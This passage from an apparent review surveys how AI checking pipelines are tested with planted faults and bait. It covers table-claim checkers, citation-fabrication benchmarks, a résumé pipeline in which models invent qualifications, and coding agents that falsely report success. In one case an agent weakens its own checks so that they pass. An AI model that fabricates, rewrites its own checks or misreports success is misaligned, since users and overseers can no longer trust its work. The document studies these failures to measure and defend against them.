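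The faults were changes to numbers in tables from two machine-learning papers. Some swapped the results of the two methods, and others moved a number just far enough to reverse a comparison, or further. The researchers kept a change only if it affected only the intended cells and made a true comparison false, which left 553 faults. Merging identical inputs left 504 packets of evidence, of which 485 contradicted the claim and 19 supported it.

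Each packet went to the rule-based checker and two gpt-6-luna judges, one with a calculator. A fault counted as detected only if the method reported that the evidence contradicted the claim and cited, with the right numbers, a comparison that the fault had changed.

| Result | Rule-based checker | Direct judge | Judge with calculator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faults detected, of 553 | 553 | 342 | 319 |
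| Correct verdicts, of 504 | 504 | 458 | 385 |
| Packets with the same verdict in all five runs, of 504 | ran once | 396 | 259 |
| False alarms on 19 supporting packets | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direct judge gave the correct verdict on 91% of packets but detected only 62% of the faults. In 127 of its 211 misses, it rejected the claim for a valid reason unrelated to the planted fault. This could happen easily because 265 of the faults went into a table in one of the two papers that already contradicted the claim elsewhere, so "contradicted" was the correct verdict even without the planted fault. The direct judge detected 51% of the faults in that paper and 72% in the other.

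The verdicts alone are a weak measure here because rejecting every packet would have been right 96% of the time, more often than either judge was. The methods raised no false alarms, but with only 19 supporting packets, that is weak evidence that they would rarely reject a sound claim.

The apparent drop in detection with the calculator is mostly an effect of the test's limits. The judge called the calculator in only 44 of the 504 scored runs, and 37 of those 44 then stopped because the conversation had become too long. Unfinished runs counted as failures. On the 447 packets that both judges finished, the judge with the calculator detected 318 of the 484 faults and the judge without it detected 307. The judge with the calculator still gave fewer correct verdicts, 383 against 415. The scoring program also marked 26 citations as arithmetic errors because the judge gave the right difference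 with the opposite sign, but the instructions had not defined which sign to use.

Over five runs, the direct judge changed its verdict at least once on more than a fifth of the packets, and the judge with the calculator did so on nearly half. The number of faults detected varied between runs by up to 14 for the direct judge and 30 for the judge with the calculator. A single run can therefore make one judge look better than another by chance. The checker uses fixed rules, so it always gives the same verdict on the same evidence. Each check took under two seconds, compared with 15 to 17 for the judges.

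The checker scored perfectly because the separate program that worked out the correct answers applied the same explicit test and shared the checker's code for reading the evidence. That program used exact arithmetic, so the score confirms that the checker calculates correctly once someone has given it the right test. The score would not expose a test that misstates the claim.

Even the calculation depends on a rounding tolerance. By default, the checker ignores differences smaller than half a unit in the last printed digit. He and colleagues varied this tolerance on 24 of the faults, 18 of which had moved a number by a single unit. The checker caught all 24 at the default, missed 12 with a tolerance of one full unit, and caught only the six swaps with a tolerance of two. Planting only large numerical errors would make almost any tolerance appear to work, without testing whether the checker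 catches small ones.

ARATest also found errors that nobody had planted. Of the 40 published claims it could decide, eight failed. The researchers traced four failures to the source papers and four to how the evidence was prepared, including one where a tool had swapped two column headings. The text of one source paper gives a training speed 8.4 times that of a rival method, but the times in its table give a ratio of 8.66. Its authors confirmed the error. These findings show that the checker can catch natural errors, but they don't measure how many it misses.

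### Matching a free-text complaint to the fault

In VERA, a stage's verdict shows which kind of mistake it reports. When a judge answers in ordinary prose, someone must also decide whether any of the problems it lists is the planted fault. Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, automated this step for judges of class diagrams, which show the concepts that a software system must represent, such as a library and its books, with their properties and relationships. The judge compares a diagram with a written description of the system and lists what is wrong.

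Eleven operators damage the diagrams. Five follow fixed rules, such as removing a class or reversing a relationship. The other six use a language model to add something that doesn't belong, such as a technical component, a plausible concept that isn't in the description, or a concept from an unrelated field. It is hard to be sure that a plausible addition is wrong, and removing a class would improve the diagram if the class was unnecessary.

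Each operator also writes a short description of its fault, such as "the class Library is missing". A program converts this description and each of the judge's complaints into numerical representations of their meaning, and counts a detection if any complaint is similar enough to the description. This takes little computation, but it may accept a complaint that mentions the right class but makes the wrong criticism. A judge that lists many complaints also has more chances of a match.

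On ten undamaged diagrams, the judges (six combinations of model and instructions) made 428 complaints in 60 reports. After human review, the researchers accepted 63.7% of the complaints from GPT-5.3-Codex, 35.5% from GPT-5-mini and 31.6% from a small Gemma model. More detailed instructions raised the accepted share from 26.9% to 48.6% across the three models.

Delcourt and colleagues found that the mutation test and the human review largely agreed on which combinations were better. The human review is an uncertain standard, because the reviewers initially gave the same label to only 65% of the complaints and an additional reviewer settled the rest. The agreement across six combinations supports using planted faults to choose between judges, but it does not establish that a judge's detection rate predicts how many natural errors it will find.

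### Errors that never reach the right stage

Planting a fault directly in a stage's input tests that stage under favourable conditions, because in real use an earlier stage may lose the error before it arrives. For example, VERA can audit only records that it can read. Five of the six models it audited produced readable records at least 97% of the time, but Nemotron, a small model from Nvidia, failed to do so in about a quarter of attempts. Planting faults in finished records cannot measure how often this happens.

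For ARATest the loss is much larger. An AI agent tried to write explicit tests for 243 claims, but only 54 (22%) got a test that an AI reviewer considered faithful and that the available evidence could fill. Most of the other claims needed a different kind of verification, such as a mathematical proof. The researchers had designed the tool's catalogue of tests using these same claims, so the share may be lower for new papers. The checker's perfect detection rate applies only to claims that have a faithful test.

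*sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that checks references. It looks up each cited work in public databases, compares the title, authors and year with the citation, and checks whether the journal has retracted the work. If the full text is available, the program downloads it and a language model decides whether the relevant passages support the claim. In a test on 30 previously unseen papers, the program caught 98.5% of the planted errors. A language model also judged which of the program's flags were false alarms, so the false-alarm results depend on a model that can make mistakes too.

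Samsonau describes a typical case as a paper with 50 references, 30 of which have full text that the program can download. For the other 20, the program can confirm that the cited work exists but has no text to check for support. A trap that misrepresents one of those 20 works would pass even if the language model never made a mistake.

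## Citation checkers tested on planted and naturally fabricated references

A pipeline should be able to check fairly easily whether a cited work exists, because a program can look it up in databases that list most published papers. But databases have gaps, genuine references contain mistakes, and a false reference may differ from a real one by a single word. Language models also invent references without being told to, so testers can collect many natural errors and see whether checkers handle them the same way as planted ones.

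### Fourteen kinds of false reference

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assembled 2,526 references for testing citation checkers, 1,036 genuine and 1,490 false. Each has separate fields for the title, authors, year and venue (the journal or conference), and some also have a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to the published work. The test covers only these details, so a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain would count as genuine.

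Nearly all the genuine records come from DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, and describe papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. A record was included only if its DOI worked (where it had one), at least two databases listed its title, and its listed authors and venue agreed. The false records come from four sources. Most are genuine records in which a program changed one or more fields by fixed rules. A language model, usually GPT-5.1, invented others. Some were built to get past particular checks, and 108 come from audits that found citations to nonexistent works in published papers.

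The false records fall into 14 types, which the authors group by the effort a person would need to expose them:

| Effort needed | Types of false reference |
|---|---|
| A single check | A DOI that leads nowhere; an invented venue; placeholder authors such as John Doe; a year in the future |
| Comparing several fields | Real authors with an invented title; a real paper at the wrong venue; a real title with another paper's authors; a preprint cited as a conference paper; a real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; a list with some authors missing |
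| A wide search or close reading | A title that is wrong by a word or two; a plausible paper that doesn't exist; a preprint with the wrong venue and year |

Each record also carries the expected results of six sub-tests, which check whether the DOI leads to a work, the title exists, the authors match, the venue is real and correct, the required fields are complete, and the databases agree with the record as a whole. Suppose a record gives the title of "Attention Is All You Need" as "Attention Is All You Want" and is otherwise correct. It passes the sub-tests for the DOI, authors, venue and completeness, and fails those for the title and database agreement. A checker that accepts this record has evidently not compared the title. Checkers usually return only one verdict per reference, so testers find a checker's weak point from the pattern of its misses across many records.

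### Wrong labels and a leaked link

A model asked to invent a paper sometimes describes a real one. Kim and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's invented papers with two databases and discarded about 12% because they resembled existing work too closely. A later audit still found 27 real papers among the 633 supposedly false records in the larger public set. A language model had written 113 of those records, and 23 of the 113 (about a fifth) described real papers despite having passed the filter.

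Such mistakes raise the scores of checkers that wrongly flag real papers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 19 of the 27 papers as false, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged eight. Under the old labels, Sonnet's 19 wrong flags would have counted as correct. The authors corrected the labels before calculating the results below.

They also found that some prompts included web links by mistake. They had meant to remove the links from the records so that the checker would have to compare the details instead of following a link. But the stored files kept the links, and a script for resuming interrupted runs read those files directly. They used the saved predictions to count the affected cases. In the worst-affected set of main results, seven of 1,119 prompts contained a link, and they conclude that the false alarm rate would have moved by less than one percentage point even if all seven verdicts had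 changed.

That bound is slightly too low. Seven out of 1,119 is 0.6%, but the false alarm rate counts only the 513 genuine records. If all seven exposed records were genuine, the rate could have moved by 7/513, or 1.4 points. This is still small compared with the differences between checkers, which are tens of points.

Kim and colleagues withhold a further 454 records as a hidden test set so that developers cannot tune their tools to it. This set is not fully independent of the public sets, because 109 of its 244 false records are altered versions of papers that appear there as genuine records. A checker that had memorised the public records might recognise the alterations. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the hidden set as a test of new alterations to partly familiar papers. The two public sets don't overlap in this way, so they are the better pair for checking whether a result holds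 on new material.

### What the checkers caught

The table shows selected results on the larger public set, which contains 606 false and 513 genuine records. The language models answered from memory except where the table lists searches or another tool.

| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
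| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught almost the same share of false references, but DeepSeek also rejected 70% of the genuine ones. Qwen3-14B, a small model, rejected nearly every reference, usually with a stated confidence of 95%. It would have ranked first among the models that answered from memory if the test had included no genuine references.

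Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more false references but also caused more false alarms. Kim and colleagues traced the false alarms to the model's tendency to reject a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv each cover only part of the literature, so a real paper is often missing from at least one. To isolate this effect, they applied two fixed rules to the same search results. Rejecting a reference when any database lacked it gave a false alarm rate of 73%, while rejecting it only when all of them lacked it gave 5%. The second rule missed more references with altered details, since a database search can still find a real paper when the reference lists a wrong author.

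The rule-based program bibtex-updater was developed alongside the test, and its stages partly mirror the six sub-tests. The ranking therefore excludes it, and its scores are treated as an upper bound. VERA's perfect scores on its own types of fault deserve caution for the same reason. The program's detection rate also depends heavily on how undecided cases are counted. It gives no firm verdict on about 14% of the records, and the 82% detection rate in the table treats these as accepted. Without them, the detection rate is 99.2% and the false alarm rate is 5.6%. The best combination in the table passes only the undecided cases to a language model, so the model cannot reject a reference that the program has already confirmed.

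Models did not always miss the types that people find hard. They caught most wholly invented papers, perhaps because nothing about them was familiar. They had the most trouble with real titles attached to the wrong authors, of which the median model caught 52%, and with titles that were wrong by a word or two, of which it caught 67%. The median model caught at least 81% of every other main type. GPT-5.1 caught every invented venue but only 45% of the swapped author lists, which require knowing exactly who wrote what. Each type has only 26 to 76 examples in this set, so a difference between two checkers on one type means little unless it exceeds roughly 22 to 39 percentage points.

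False alarm rates also vary more than a single table can show. In a smaller experiment with 150 references and four models, rewording the instructions changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models barely changed. Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September under the same model name, apparently because the service behind the name had changed. GPT-5.1 rejected 75.9% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, most of which are newer than its training data.

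Even with correct labels and stable models, the ranking depends on what counts as a false reference. Some of the planted errors describe a real paper inaccurately, for example by naming the wrong conference. An editor might want that corrected without accusing the author of fabrication. Counting flags on four such error types as false accusations moved bibtex-updater alone ahead of its combination with a language model. The public sets therefore include the type of each false record, so that a journal or conference can score checkers by its own definition.

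### An accuracy that accepting everything nearly matches

The share of correct verdicts can hide a checker's failure to detect anything. This happened when Naboulsi (2026) first validated a checker in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a preregistered study, meaning that the hypotheses and planned analysis were filed before the data were collected. Naboulsi wanted to know whether training teaches language models to invent references because answers with references look better to a careless evaluator.

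Twelve openly available models answered 900 questions about law, medicine and science under four sets of instructions. A third of the questions were bait, asking about something for which no correct reference exists. The answers contained 40,840 references. A program looked each one up in scholarly and legal databases and marked it as real, fabricated or unverifiable. A language-model judge with web search then re-examined the 31,980 references that the program had not confirmed. The judge's verdict replaced the program's only when the judge called a reference real or fabricated.

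Before using the judge at scale, Naboulsi labelled 50 references by hand without seeing its verdicts. The preregistered plan required 90% agreement. The database program alone agreed with 23 of the 50 labels (46%), and adding the judge raised agreement to 48 (96%). However, 44 of the references were real, so a checker that accepted every reference would have been right 88% of the time. The database program scored far below that baseline because it failed to confirm so many real references.

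The pipeline therefore beat the always-accept baseline by four references. Naboulsi compared the two with McNemar's test, which considers only the items that exactly one of two checkers gets right. It gave p = 0.125, so two equally good checkers would differ this much about one time in eight. The figures imply that the pipeline accepted all 44 real references and caught four of the six fabricated ones. That result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%, so the overall accuracy of 96% is almost no evidence of how well the pipeline detects fabrications.

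For the second check, Naboulsi used 150 references from the main study, selected to include many fabricated ones, and again labelled them without seeing the pipeline's evidence. Of these, 73 were fabricated, and the pipeline caught 57 of them, a detection rate of 0.781. It also wrongly flagged 16 of the other 77.

The sample deliberately overrepresented some kinds of reference, so Naboulsi weighted each reference by how many it stood for in the full study. The pipeline's weighted accuracy was 0.719, compared with 0.546 for a baseline that accepted every reference. The pipeline was right and the baseline wrong on 57 references, and the reverse was true for 21, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. Although 0.719 is lower than the earlier 96%, it is much better evidence that the pipeline works. The two figures can't show a decline because they come from different models' answers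 and from samples with very different shares of fabrications.

The second check also showed that the judge could not correct the database program's false confirmations, because it never saw the references the program had confirmed. Of 20 such references sampled, only 12 were real. When the judge overruled the program and declared a reference real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. When it declared one fabricated, it was right in 48 of 60.

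Naboulsi then had the judge review 6,852 of the references that the program had confirmed. This correction raised the overall share of answers with a fabricated reference from 30.2% to 33.6%. The estimated share rose much more, from 57.2% to 73.7%, for models that had further training after the initial stage and were asked to cite sources. The missed fabrications were concentrated where models cited most, so the uncorrected pipeline understated the effect the study set out to measure.

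The judge's behavior changed during the run. It labeled 36.9% of the first 16,500 references fabricated and 49.1% of the next 7,500, although the mix of questions and models had hardly changed. It also began searching less at that point, and its fabrication rate stayed higher even after its searching recovered. Naboulsi rejudged 500 references and found no clear sign that the change affected some experimental conditions more than others, but noted that the sample was too small to rule this out. Including a few references with known labels throughout the run would have made it possible to track the judge's detection and false alarm rates directly.

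One person supplied all the hand labels, so the study doesn't measure how often a second reader would have disagreed. Disagreement is plausible because the labeller has to judge whether a reference and a real work are the same. Naboulsi counts a real work with the wrong venue or year as real, whereas Kim and colleagues treat a wrong venue as a false reference. Detection rates from the two studies therefore can't be compared directly.

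### Rechecking a sample from each verdict

Testers can also estimate a checker's errors without planting anything, by sampling references from each verdict category and rechecking them more thoroughly. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, did this in an audit of 69,557 references that ten commercial models supplied on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. A program scored each reference from 0 to 100 on its best match in three databases, with title similarity contributing 60% and authors and year 20% each. It labelled references confirmed at 80 or more, probable at 65 to 79, and hallucinated below 65.

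Naser drew 75 references from each group, and GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for them:

| Verdict | References in the audit | Found to be real in the sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed | 40,529 | 75 of 75 |
| Probable | 16,939 | 71 of 75 |
| Hallucinated | 12,089 | 8 of 75 |

Eight of the 75 references checked in the lowest group (10.7%) were real. If the program flags only this group, about 10.7% of its flags are wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of all real references that are flagged, so it also depends on the size of each group. If the proportions in the checked references hold for the full groups, the lowest group contains about 1,300 of roughly 57,900 real references, which gives a false alarm rate of about 2%.

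Naser's headline results use a stricter rule that also counts probable matches as hallucinated. Under that rule, 41.7% of all references were hallucinated, and the rate for individual models ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%. The recheck suggests that these figures, which Naser calls conservative, are too high, because almost all the sampled probable matches were real. Weighting the three groups by size gives about 11,700 references that the recheck would not have confirmed, or 17% of the total. The stricter rule would reject about 30% of the real references.

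The choice of rule affects some models much more than others. Counting probable matches as real lowers the rate for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 from 56.8% to 22.8%, but GPT-5-mini's only from 11.4% to 9.3%. Kimi K2.5 falls from sixth place to last. Comparisons between models can therefore partly reflect how neatly they format real references.

The samples also give a detection rate of 92%, since about 10,800 of the estimated 11,700 fabrications were in the lowest group. But this assumes that none of the 40,529 confirmed references were fabricated, and a clean sample of 75 can't guarantee that. The error rate in that group could still be nearly 4%, which would add about 1,600 missed fabrications and reduce the detection rate to 81%. Because even a low error rate matters in a group this large, testers who want to know the detection rate should devote more of their rechecking to it.

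The recheck also used a language model, so any mistakes it made carry over into these estimates. All 75 of Naser's database-confirmed references appeared real, but only 12 of Naboulsi's 20 did when checked manually. The two programs matched references differently and the references came from different models, so neither result disproves the other. It would still be worth having a person check some of Naser's confirmed references before relying on the 92%.

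### How planted fakes differ from those found in papers

In January 2026 GPTZero, which makes software for detecting machine-written text, reported 100 fabricated references that had passed peer review in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Kim and colleagues added cases from this and other audits to their test, which allows a comparison with the references they falsified themselves.

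Natural fakes usually combine several false details because they typically cite a paper that doesn't exist. A typical planted fake might instead have a real title, authors and venue with a dead DOI. Of the 80 public records from real papers, 63 (79%) had more than one false field, compared with 13% of those made by editing genuine records. Of 72 natural fakes classified in detail, 40 were complete inventions, while only three attached the wrong authors to a real paper.

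A reference with more false fields gives a checker more chances to detect an error. Bibtex-updater caught all the references with several false fields but only 74.7% of those with one. Sonnet 4.6 caught 95.2% of those with several and 87.7% of those with one. A test made mainly of single edits can therefore underestimate how well such checkers would do on fakes like those in the NeurIPS papers.

Planted fakes can also be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, depending on who or what made them, and their difficulty doesn't always match what testers intended. GPT-5.1 caught 89.1% of the 46 natural fakes, which came from published papers. Among the planted fakes, it caught all 60 in the group meant to get past checks, 84.6% of the ordinary edits, and only 65.6% of those written by a language model, most of which it had written itself. Two other models also did worst on the model-written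 fakes.

The collection of natural fakes has its own bias, because it contains only those that somebody found. Invented papers are easier to find in an audit than real papers with one wrong author, so subtle errors are probably more common than the collection suggests. Walters and Wilder's 2023 set of ChatGPT references avoids this problem because they checked all 636 by hand, not just those a detector had flagged. Kim and colleagues converted the journal articles in this set into 172 genuine and 169 false records. They left out 34 articles whose only important errors were in the year, volume or page numbers, because none of their 14 types covered these.

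On this set bibtex-updater caught all 139 invented articles but only three of the 12 real articles with the wrong authors. GPT-5.1 did about as badly on the wrong authors, so the weakness found with planted fakes also appears with natural ones. GPT-3.5, the older ChatGPT model, mostly invented articles, and Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of its false references. GPT-4 invented fewer articles and made subtler mistakes in citing real ones, and Sonnet caught only 58% of its false references. If this trend continues with newer models, fakes with a single wrong detail will come to resemble natural errors more closely than the NeurIPS cases do.

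False alarm rates differed even more than detection rates between the two collections. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater as an optional tool rejected 47% of the genuine conference papers but only 4.5% of the genuine journal articles, which the databases cover well. Qwen3-235B rejected 53% of the genuine conference papers and 86% of the genuine journal articles. So a test needs genuine references from the field where people will use the checker, as well as realistic fakes.

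The program that converted ChatGPT's text to structured records also introduced an error by dropping the last author from some references. As a result, bibtex-updater rejected genuine articles and caught some false ones for the wrong reason, which raised both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The researchers found the fault by reading every miss and false alarm.

Some tests contain only known fakes, so they can't show whether a checker also rejects genuine references. One part of *HALLMARK* consists of 121 false records and one genuine record, included to reveal whether a model has memorised the data. *HALLMARK* reports only the detection rate for this part. It also describes the opposite gap in an audit by Topaz and colleagues, who searched 2.5 million biomedical papers for fabricated references. The audit's validation estimated how many of the flags were correct, but not how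 many fabrications the audit had missed.

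## A hiring pipeline baited with requirements the candidate does not meet

Kim and colleagues could add a natural fake to their test only after somebody had found it in a published paper. With bait, testers know in advance where to look for an error. For example, the orthodontics test in Allaf and Ozcan's *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026) included 45 questions about things that do not exist, so any answer that elaborated on them was wrong. Takano's study of a hiring pipeline used subtler bait and also tested two ways of stopping the resulting errors.

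In the pipeline's three stages, a language model rewrites a candidate's résumé to suit a job description, writes interview questions, and gives feedback on the answers. A false claim in the rewritten résumé can therefore become the premise of an interview question. Takano paired each of ten invented résumés with two job descriptions. Each of the 20 pairs included one plausible job requirement that the résumé did not support, such as a skill, a credential or experience in a particular field.

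Takano ran every pair three times under each of three conditions, for 180 runs in all:

- no protection;
- a guardrail, meaning instructions in the prompt against unsupported claims;
- a human checkpoint, where one reviewer corrected the rewritten résumé before the next stage.

The checkpoint condition used the same prompt as the unprotected one, so its drafts also show what the model did without protection.

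To score each rewritten résumé, a judge compared it with a sheet of the candidate's true claims and a list of qualifications the candidate lacked. The list included the bait in 19 of the 20 pairs, which left 57 measurable résumés per condition. In the remaining pair, the bait was a language level that the list did not cover. The lists also contained qualifications that the employer had not asked for, so Takano could separate induced fabrications, where the model claimed to meet the baited requirement, from unprompted ones, where it claimed something else on the list.

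### Which protection stopped which fabrication

| Result | Drafts before review | After review | With guardrail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baits taken, of 57 | 27 | 1 | 3 |
| Unprompted claims from the list, per résumé | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Fabrications of every kind, per résumé | 6.88 | 2.82 | 0.92 |

Without protection, the model took nearly half the baits. Takano concludes that the checkpoint was the best defence, but it beat the guardrail by only two résumés out of 57, which could easily be chance. The difference in unprompted claims is clearer. The guardrail eliminated those on the list, while the rates in the table imply that the reviewer removed only about eight of 20.

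The same reviewer removed 26 of 27 baited claims but fewer than half of the unprompted ones. Takano attributes this to the last step of the review, a check of every requirement in the job description. That check led the reviewer straight to the baited claims, whereas the reviewer had to notice a claim that matched no requirement while comparing the response with the candidate's true claims. Without the final check, a reviewer might have missed many more of the baited claims.

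The 60 drafts contained 413 fabrications, including altered claims and dropped qualifiers, but only 27 were baited claims. After review, 169 fabrications remained, and only one was a baited claim. Someone who looked only at the baited claims would conclude that the checkpoint had almost solved the problem, although 75% of the reviewed résumés still contained a fabrication. The guardrail left far fewer fabrications in total, but half of its résumés had at least one.

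The line between induced and unprompted fabrication is less sharp than the scoring suggests. Most of the fabrications were new claims that were not on any list, but some of these were probably still prompted by the job description as a whole. In a separate assessment of how well the résumés suited the job, the unprotected ones scored 4.88 and the guardrail ones 4.55. Takano attributes part of this advantage to invented qualifications, so a quality score of this kind can reward a model for fabricating what the job description asks for.

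These results depend on one reviewer and on a judge that was right in 18 of 20 checked cases. Every job description also contained a bait, so the test did not directly measure how often the model would have claimed the same qualification without one. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) compares results with and without bait for models that read an agent's records and add safeguards against the failures they find. When the records showed only legal moves but contained a pattern that looked like a broken rule, the models invented a failure in 15 of 60 runs. They invented none when the pattern was absent. Eleven of the 15 came from one model, GLM-5.1, so the average rate of 25% is not typical of the models tested.

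### Baits close to real experience

The most effective bait in the hiring study asked for experience in employer branding, or promoting a company to potential staff. The candidate had worked in marketing, and the model presented this work as employer-branding strategy. Takano had predicted that such a bait would work well. The model can make the candidate appear to qualify by slightly changing the description of a real job, without inventing a job or certificate. The evidence for a general rule is limited because it comes from 19 baits, each tried three times per condition.

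Unprompted changes followed a different pattern. Four of the résumés combined two specialties, and the model mixed them up more often when they were less closely related. For a designer who also built websites, it altered a role or its scope 12 times in 12 drafts and invented the title "Design Engineer". For a candidate with experience in German law and in localization, the adaptation of products for other countries, it did so 36 times, turning legal work into leadership of localization programmes. Each level of relatedness was represented by only one résumé, so this finding is tentative, but it suggests that baits close to the candidate's experience would not provoke some errors.

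In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) used similar bait on 25 invented résumés. Their job descriptions asked, for example, for experience with cloud services from both Amazon and Microsoft. In one case, the model rewrote a job that had used only Amazon's data tools to say that it had used Microsoft's. GPT-4.1-nano produced 62 detected errors without protection, 55 of which were cloud services that the original job did not mention. It produced none when the only protection was rules in the prompt.

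This appears to contradict Takano's finding that half of the guardrail résumés still contained a fabrication because the two studies counted different things. Indukuri and Agrawal used four programs that checked for new cloud providers, technologies too recent for the job, missing bullet points, and changes to company names or job titles. An invented achievement, such as a 90% cut in response time, would pass all four. Takano's judge counted any claim that the original résumé did not support.

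There were also no errors for the other four layers of protection to catch. Indukuri and Agrawal argue that weaker models and more random output show the need for these layers. However, they tested the prompt rules alone in only one of their 16 conditions, so the results do not separate the later layers' contribution from the prompt's. The layer for cloud services cannot be assessed in any condition, because it used the same detection program that counted the errors.

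### When the model does not take the bait

Takano also ran the unprotected pipeline with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It took two of the 19 measurable baits (10.5%), compared with 47% for the original model, but 90% of its résumés still contained a fabrication, with an average of 4.65 each. The bait rate fell by more than three quarters, but the number of fabrications fell by only about a third, so measuring only the bait rate would have greatly overstated the improvement.

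Fewer baited errors also make the checkpoint harder to assess. If it removes 26 of 27 baited claims, its true removal rate could still be as low as about 81%, even ignoring that each pair was repeated. At the rate Fable 5 makes them, 57 résumés would contain about six baited claims, and if the checkpoint removed all six, its true rate could still be as low as 54%. Collecting 27 baited claims from Fable 5 would take about 260 résumés.

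*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) studies coding agents that work unattended and may report success when their program is wrong. In a protective layer called Autopilot, a model first divides the goal into steps, each with a check that a program can run. The agent can report success only after all the checks have run and passed. Deng proves that such a report is always true if the checks are reliable and together cover the whole goal.

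The test suite had seven small programming tasks, including three that Deng had added because the obvious solution is wrong. One task was to write a function that adds a file name to a folder's path without allowing access to anything outside the folder. Python's usual command for this ignores the folder if the name begins with a slash, so a user could reach system files. The obvious solutions failed hidden tests, which confirmed that the traps were real.

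Two strong models nevertheless solved all seven tasks, both with Autopilot and with ReAct, a simpler agent that decides for itself when it has finished. All 28 runs produced correct programs and neither system made a false report, so the test could not show whether Autopilot would have stopped one. Deng reported this as a null result and repeated the suite with weaker models.

In 42 runs across three weaker models, five reports of success looked false, but two of these were due to faults in the test setup. The other three were indeed false, and all came from Autopilot running on the weakest model. The model had written checks that did not match the goal. In one simple task, it changed the required file name from `hello.py` to `hellopy.py` and dropped the requirement for a test, and the agent then passed these checks. Deng added an auditor that compares the plan with the goal before work begins.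 The false reports disappeared, but completed tasks also fell from two of seven to none.

A larger experiment used 20 trap tasks and 50 real bugs from open-source software. Three models attempted each task five times with Autopilot and five times with StateFlow, which also works in steps but does not require the checks to pass. On the trap tasks, Autopilot made five false reports in 300 runs and StateFlow made ten, a difference that could be due to chance. On the real bugs, Autopilot made five false reports in 750 runs and StateFlow made 253.

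Most of StateFlow's false reports came from one of the two strong models that had solved all seven tasks in the suite. Across all 70 tasks, that model falsely reported success in 65% of its StateFlow runs, compared with 4% and 7% for the other two models. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the tasks were harder and the agent system was different. But the model's perfect record on the traps did not predict how it would behave on real work.

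The results on real bugs also don't cleanly measure how well Autopilot's checks work. Autopilot fixed none of these bugs. It reported success in five runs, falsely each time, and stopped without claiming success in the other 745. Over the whole experiment, 93% of such stops happened because the auditor had rejected the plan before the agent began. An agent that never starts can't make a false report, so the number of false reports is low mostly because Autopilot so often stopped before the agent began.

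Stronger models still fall for some bait. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on medical cases that each contained one invented detail. The models elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. A warning in the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%. The group later tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025). According to a summary by the software vendor Respan, GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. This bait may be harder to resist than Takano's because the user presents the false detail as a fact about the patient, while the hiring model is given the true résumé.

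The selection of baits can also favour strong models. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes 67 traps, each kept only if a leading model could find the correct answer. That rule excludes impossible questions but, as the researchers acknowledge, it also raises the best models' scores. To avoid counting unrelated errors as taking the bait, the researchers calculated in advance the wrong answer that each trap should produce, and counted a model as caught only if every part of its answer came within 2% of that prediction.

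### Editing the error in instead

Deng could have tested Autopilot's checks without waiting for a model to fall into a trap. The flawed programs used to validate the hidden tests were already available, and placing them in an agent's work would have guaranteed errors for the checks to catch, however capable the model. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* planted errors because natural ones are hard to control across different formats of the same reasoning. The researchers made 42 flawed versions of correct solutions and checked by hand that each had exactly one intended error. For one set of questions, though, only two of the six formats allowed a clean edit.

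A guaranteed error may still be one that the model would not make. Two strong models had not produced Deng's flawed programs, so catching those programs would be little evidence that a pipeline catches the errors these models do make. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, give an illustrative example from systems that answer questions about databases. Asked how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical, a model counts the rows that name the state and answers two. The correct number is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in each site's code. A tester who edits answers can easily plant a reference to a missing table or a number that appears in no result, and Venkat and Anjali's system checks for both. Neither check would catch this mistake, since the column exists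 and the query does return two.

Editing a finished résumé also cannot test the guardrail in Takano's pipeline, which acts while the model is writing. A false qualification added afterward would still test the reviewer.

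## Errors planted in scientific papers

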